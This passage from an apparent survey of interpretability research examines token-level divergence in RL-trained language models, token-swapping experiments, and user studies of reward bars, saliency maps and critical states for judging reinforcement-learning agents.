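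The idea that losing entropy is what improves performance is more doubtful. Performance and entropy each move steadily in one direction during an ordinary run, so a close fit between their curves doesn't show that one causes the other. Cui and colleagues got past the ceiling by restricting how far training could change the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, gives average scores for Qwen2.5-32B of 45.8% with GRPO and 52.2% with the better of two such restrictions, which kept entropy more than ten times higher. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other work with the opposite result, in which researchers improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, describes one family of runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening and another in which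 entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged.

Average token entropy also depends on the proportion of responses that succeed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* finds higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones. Suppose the entropy is 0.6 in failures and 0.3 in successes, and all responses are equally long. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the average falls from 0.54 to 0.36, even though the entropy within each group is unchanged. The paper also estimates that the range of correct strategies narrowed during training, but this estimate relies on a language model's judgments of the reasoning.

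### Does a large shift mark a reasoning step?

A spike of divergence at the word "Wait" is, by itself, poor evidence that training taught the model to stop and check its work there. Meng and colleagues list the tokens that appear most often at highly divergent positions, and the list includes function words and fragments of equations as well as words that sound like reasoning. "The" is on the list, even though most of its occurrences have almost no divergence.

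Some shifts are in how the model presents its answer. RLVR rewards only answers that the checking program can read, so a model can score better by writing its answer in the required form. This could explain why divergence rises late in the response. Divergence at the start may come from a new approach to the problem or a new way of opening responses, and a plot of the amount of divergence would look the same in either case.

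Small shifts matter too, because they add up. Meng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If the average is only 0.001 per token, the total over a 4,000-token response is 4. A typical response is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the model that generated it as under the other, even if the plot shows no spikes.

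The choice of prefixes affects what the sum measures. It gives the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model on text written by the trained model, and the divergence in the opposite direction on text written by the base model. The two kinds of text also contain different states. If the base model makes an arithmetic mistake, the trained model may give "Wait" a high probability on the next line, but it might never have made that mistake in its own text.

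In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models on text the base model wrote for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by always choosing the most probable token. The trained model's top token differed from the base model's at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and was outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12%. Changes are therefore sparse with either source of prefixes. However, the two studies used different models, problems and measures, so their percentages don't show how much the source of the prefixes matters. Running one pair of models on both sets of text would show this.

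Akgül and colleagues also found that the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times higher where its top token differed from the trained model's, and they infer that RLVR corrects the model at its decision points. But the top token also changes most easily when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a relative logit change of about 0.04 can reverse their order, compared with about 4.6 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. Random changes to the logits would produce the same association, so testing the inference requires a baseline for chance differences, for instance from training runs that differ only in seed.

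### Swapping tokens between the models

Plots of divergence show where two models differ, but not whether the differences affect the answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) makes a related point, that analyses of important tokens can remain correlational if they only rank positions. To test the effect directly, Meng and colleagues let one model write the response and switched to the other at divergent positions:

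1. Compute both models' distributions for the next token.
2. If their Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds a threshold, draw the token from the second model. Otherwise, draw it from the first.
3. Add the token to the text and repeat.
4. After a set number of switches, let the first model finish alone.

The thresholds for the Qwen2.5-32B experiments ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table leaves out switches where the second model drew the same token as the first.

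| Test and training method | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
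| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Switching a few dozen tokens to the SimpleRL model's choices raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's, and switching a similar number to the base model's choices removed the trained model's gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were switched, and even the first few had a measurable effect. These results provide much stronger evidence than the plots do that the choices at divergent positions account for the gain.

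On AIME 2025, the mixture scored over 14%, compared with 12.7% for the SimpleRL model itself. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may sometimes avoid the trained model's failures. But the difference may be due to chance, because with 30 problems and 32 responses to each, its standard error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points.

The mixture is expected to match the trained model at a threshold of zero, because every token then comes from a distribution identical to the trained model's. The informative result is how few tokens have to change. The switch points did not come from the base model alone, since the trained model processed the text at every step and its distribution determined both when to switch and what to write.

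The same caution applies even more strongly to an experiment by Akgül and colleagues. They replaced the base model's token wherever the trained model preferred another, and the resulting accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. Because both models always wrote their most probable token, replacing every token they disagreed on reproduces the trained model's response. Their control, which instead inserted a random token from the base model's top 20, is more useful. Its accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so merely disturbing the text at these points doesn't help. But many of those random tokens must have been poor continuations. A more demanding control would take tokens from a model that had changed as much in training without getting better at mathematics.

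In another version, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2. This changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model on one of the four pairs and produced smaller gains on others. Entropy can therefore help locate useful places to intervene, but the trained model still supplied the tokens here.

Token swapping shows that a set of choices affects accuracy, but not that each choice is a step in the reasoning. A token that leads the base model to put its answer in the required format would also raise the score. Scoring the base model's answers by hand, whatever their format, would show how much of the gain comes from formatting. Meng and colleagues observe that the base model's substitutes were mostly plausible, and often interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, yet they still derailed the response.

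A training experiment in the same paper only weakly supports the idea of special tokens. Giving extra weight to tokens whose distributions had recently changed a lot raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, while giving extra weight to tokens that had changed little raised it to 44.9%. If the most changed tokens were the only ones worth learning from, the second scheme should have done clearly worse than the first.

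A researcher can test whether a particular token matters by fixing the prefix, forcing each candidate token in turn, and having the same model finish the response many times. If the base model reaches the right answer in 30% of 200 attempts after "So" and 31% of 200 after "Wait", even a large shift in preference between the two tokens has no detectable effect on its accuracy. If the figure after "Wait" is 45%, the choice matters for that model at that point. "Wait" might still help only because it makes the response longer, or because similar responses in the training data tended to be correct. Forcing "Hold on" instead would test whether the benefit depends on the exact word.

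## Do these displays help people judge an agent?

A display of an agent's preferences could make readers feel better informed, help them predict the agent's next action more accurately, or help them predict what it will do in situations unlike those they have seen. Feeling better informed does not guarantee better predictions. Someone who has studied the maze agent's probabilities at ten junctions may feel sure of how it works and still be wrong about what it will do when the exit moves.

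### Reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested two kinds of display on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank must attack one of the four objects around it, some friendly and some hostile. The agent gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to friends or itself.

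The agent learned action values with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, and after training it always made the attack with the highest value. The researchers had split the reward into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort, and used a separate network for each:

Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all reward types c

*Reward bars* show these six values for every attack. Suppose one attack has bars of +120 for an enemy fort and −40 for a friendly one, while another has a single bar of +70. The totals are 80 and 70, so the agent chooses the first attack. The bars also show the harm it accepts by doing so. The other display was a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much the estimated value changed.

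One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants looked at the game and predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and their group's display. If the bars had been visible earlier, participants could have picked the attack with the highest total. Because they predicted first, the experiment tested what they had learned from the displays for earlier decisions.

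Afterwards the participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Four basic ideas, such as attacking enemies rather than friends, were worth 100 points in total. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, and the published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither display significantly improved scores by itself.

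Part of this gain may come from the tutorial. A description earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also showed, as the tutorial had not, that the agent's estimates included heavy losses from hitting friends, even for many attacks on enemies. SARSA learns the value of the policy as it behaves during training, including its random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends. The trained agent no longer explored, but its estimates still included those losses. Eight people noticed that the estimates were too pessimistic, and all eight had seen the bars.

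Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied widely across the 14 decisions, and no group got better as it went through them. On one map the agent ignored an enemy tank that threatened a friendly city, and only 19 of the 124 participants predicted its choice. Thirteen of them had seen the bars, and the two groups with bars also did best on the other two maps with an enemy tank. None of the six reward types covers tanks, which may be why the bars helped there.

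At three other decisions, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. However, if the four groups had ranked in random order at every decision, this pattern would still have appeared three or more times in about one experiment out of ten. The number of people who ran out of time is better evidence of overload. In a shorter report of the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the researchers count 17 occasions when someone with both displays ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. People who had seen the bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who had seen only the maps.

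The bars may have distracted people from the game. People who saw only the bars often predicted an attack by imagining what its bars would look like. On average, they referred to the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 explanations, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no display.

No group saw only the total value of each action, the display closest to a plot of action preferences. The experiment therefore can't show whether the preferences themselves were useful or only their breakdown by type of reward.

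### Choosing which states to show

Nobody can inspect a self-driving car's preferences in every traffic situation, so a display can show only some of them. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) selects states where the choice of action matters most. It calls these *critical states*, a broader use of the term than in the Racetrack tool, where it means only states just before a crash.

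They give two definitions. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there falls below a threshold, or if the following gap exceeds one:

gap(s) = highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over all actions a

If three corridors are worth 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the gap between the best value and the average is 0.01. If one is worth 0.90 and the other two are worth 0, the gap is 0.60. The gap stays small when only one action among many is bad. With 200 steering angles, of which 199 are worth 1 and one is worth 0, it is 0.005.

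Entropy is a sensible guide to critical states only for policies trained with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, a policy may become nearly deterministic everywhere, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable even for policies trained with the bonus, because a policy can exploit quirks of its simulator to raise its entropy, and used them in their driving study.

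HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, also uses gaps in action value. Saulières describes its output as a set of important trajectories that summarise the agent's behaviour. A trajectory shows what follows from an action but takes longer to watch than a single state.

Huang and colleagues first studied how people react to faults in a set of critical states. They divided 72 online participants among six conditions in the video game Pong. Five groups saw sets assembled by hand, and the sixth was told only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants' trust fell sharply when a set showed the paddle making a wrong move, but did not fall significantly when a set left out an important situation.

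This is a serious weakness, because a policy that has failed to learn that a situation matters will not mark it as critical, and the viewer has to notice that it is missing. People also intervened more than they needed to. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still wanted to take control in a critical situation much like one the policy had just handled correctly.

In the driving study, 60 people compared two trained policies. The first had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps, and the second had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. The crash rates were close, but the second policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, a selection of random states, or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations, seven of them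 critical.

People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. The other two groups did not make this distinction. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference between the policies was not significant.

Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy, on average across the seven critical situations. The weaker policy could not handle at least two of the seven, so some of the added trust may have been misplaced. The result is good evidence that people could tell the two policies apart, but it does not show that they knew where the weaker one would fail.

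### Spotting a policy that relies on hints

Two agents can play equally well for different reasons. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained two such agents to copy an expert program at Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. One agent saw a few pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most probable action, while the other saw random pixels there and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

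Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents and judged which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps.

| Students' choice | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The agent that learned from the game | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 18 students chose correctly, up from 11 without them. Many of them explained that the other agent was watching "the green dots". But everyone saw the videos without maps first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers because they thought a second round meant they should. The maps were also less helpful for the sound agent. The share of students who named the ball as its main source of information fell from 41.9% to 32.3%.

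A plot of action probabilities would probably not have exposed the hints, since both agents had learned to imitate the same expert. Changing the hint pixels and plotting the probabilities again would have exposed them, because only one agent should follow a false hint.

### What readers have gained from displays of preferences

None of these experiments showed people a plot of action probabilities. Anderson and colleagues showed action values divided by type of reward, while Huang and colleagues used action values to choose the states but showed only what the car did. The studies are early and small, with students or online workers judging simple agents. A more recent study, *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), examines what people infer about an agent's learning by watching it. Participants saw six videos of "robots" in training, three for each of two tasks, so the study covers how people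 interpret behaviour rather than preferences.

The evidence that displays make people feel informed is indirect. People who saw critical states were more willing to leave a policy in control, but someone can be willing to rely on an agent without feeling that they understand it. In the strategy game, people with both displays described the agent better, which shows that they had learned something but not whether they felt informed.

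Readers can easily predict the next action if they can see the agent's current preferences and it always takes the action it most prefers. In the strategy game, there was no evidence that the displays generally helped people predict actions when those preferences were hidden. Reward bars seemed to help on maps with an enemy tank, but not consistently on other maps.

The driving study comes closest to testing how well people judge an agent's behaviour in new states, but it asked them whether they would intervene, not what the car would do. A more direct test would show one group the maze agent's full action distributions at twenty junctions and another group only the actions the agent took there. Both groups would then predict its moves in mazes where the exit is in a new place.

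### Expert readers and untested explanations

Researchers also often publish the conclusions they draw from displays. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, inferred from their maps that a strong Breakout agent switches into a "tunneling mode", where it aims the ball at one part of the wall to break through.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which interpreted the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of which also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had further evidence. One was supported by more saliency maps from other runs, and the other two were tested by changing the image to see how the agent responded.

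These counts show that researchers seldom tested their explanations, though the explanations may still have been right. To see how such explanations could fail, Atrey and colleagues trained their own agents and tested three hypotheses based on the maps. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects directly, so each altered screen still showed a possible state of the game.

The first hypothesis was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise a tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's position, which weakens the map as evidence that the agent was aiming. The test did not measure where the agent sent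 the ball, so it doesn't rule out aiming.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game of collecting points in a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, yet the highlighting hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how changing it would affect play.

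The impression that enemies also became more salient when they came close was mostly mistaken. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

Some of these problems are specific to saliency maps, which are *attributions*: they assign responsibility for an output to parts of the input, and different methods can do this differently. The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs a small area of the screen and compares the new logits z′ with the original ones z:

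saliency = half the sum of (z(a) − z′(a))² over all actions a

If a blur raises all four of a policy's logits by 1, the saliency is 2, although the action probabilities have not changed. A plot of action probabilities shows the policy's output directly, so the Amidar result could not occur in the same form. If the probabilities stayed the same in every state, an agent that samples from them would also behave the same way.

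The lesson does apply to explanations people add to a probability plot. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which feature stands out, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should result. Moving the maze agent's exit would test such a claim, and Mini and colleagues ran a similar test with the cheese. Their measurements were easier to interpret than a second saliency map because a change in the action probabilities is itself a change in the policy's behaviour.
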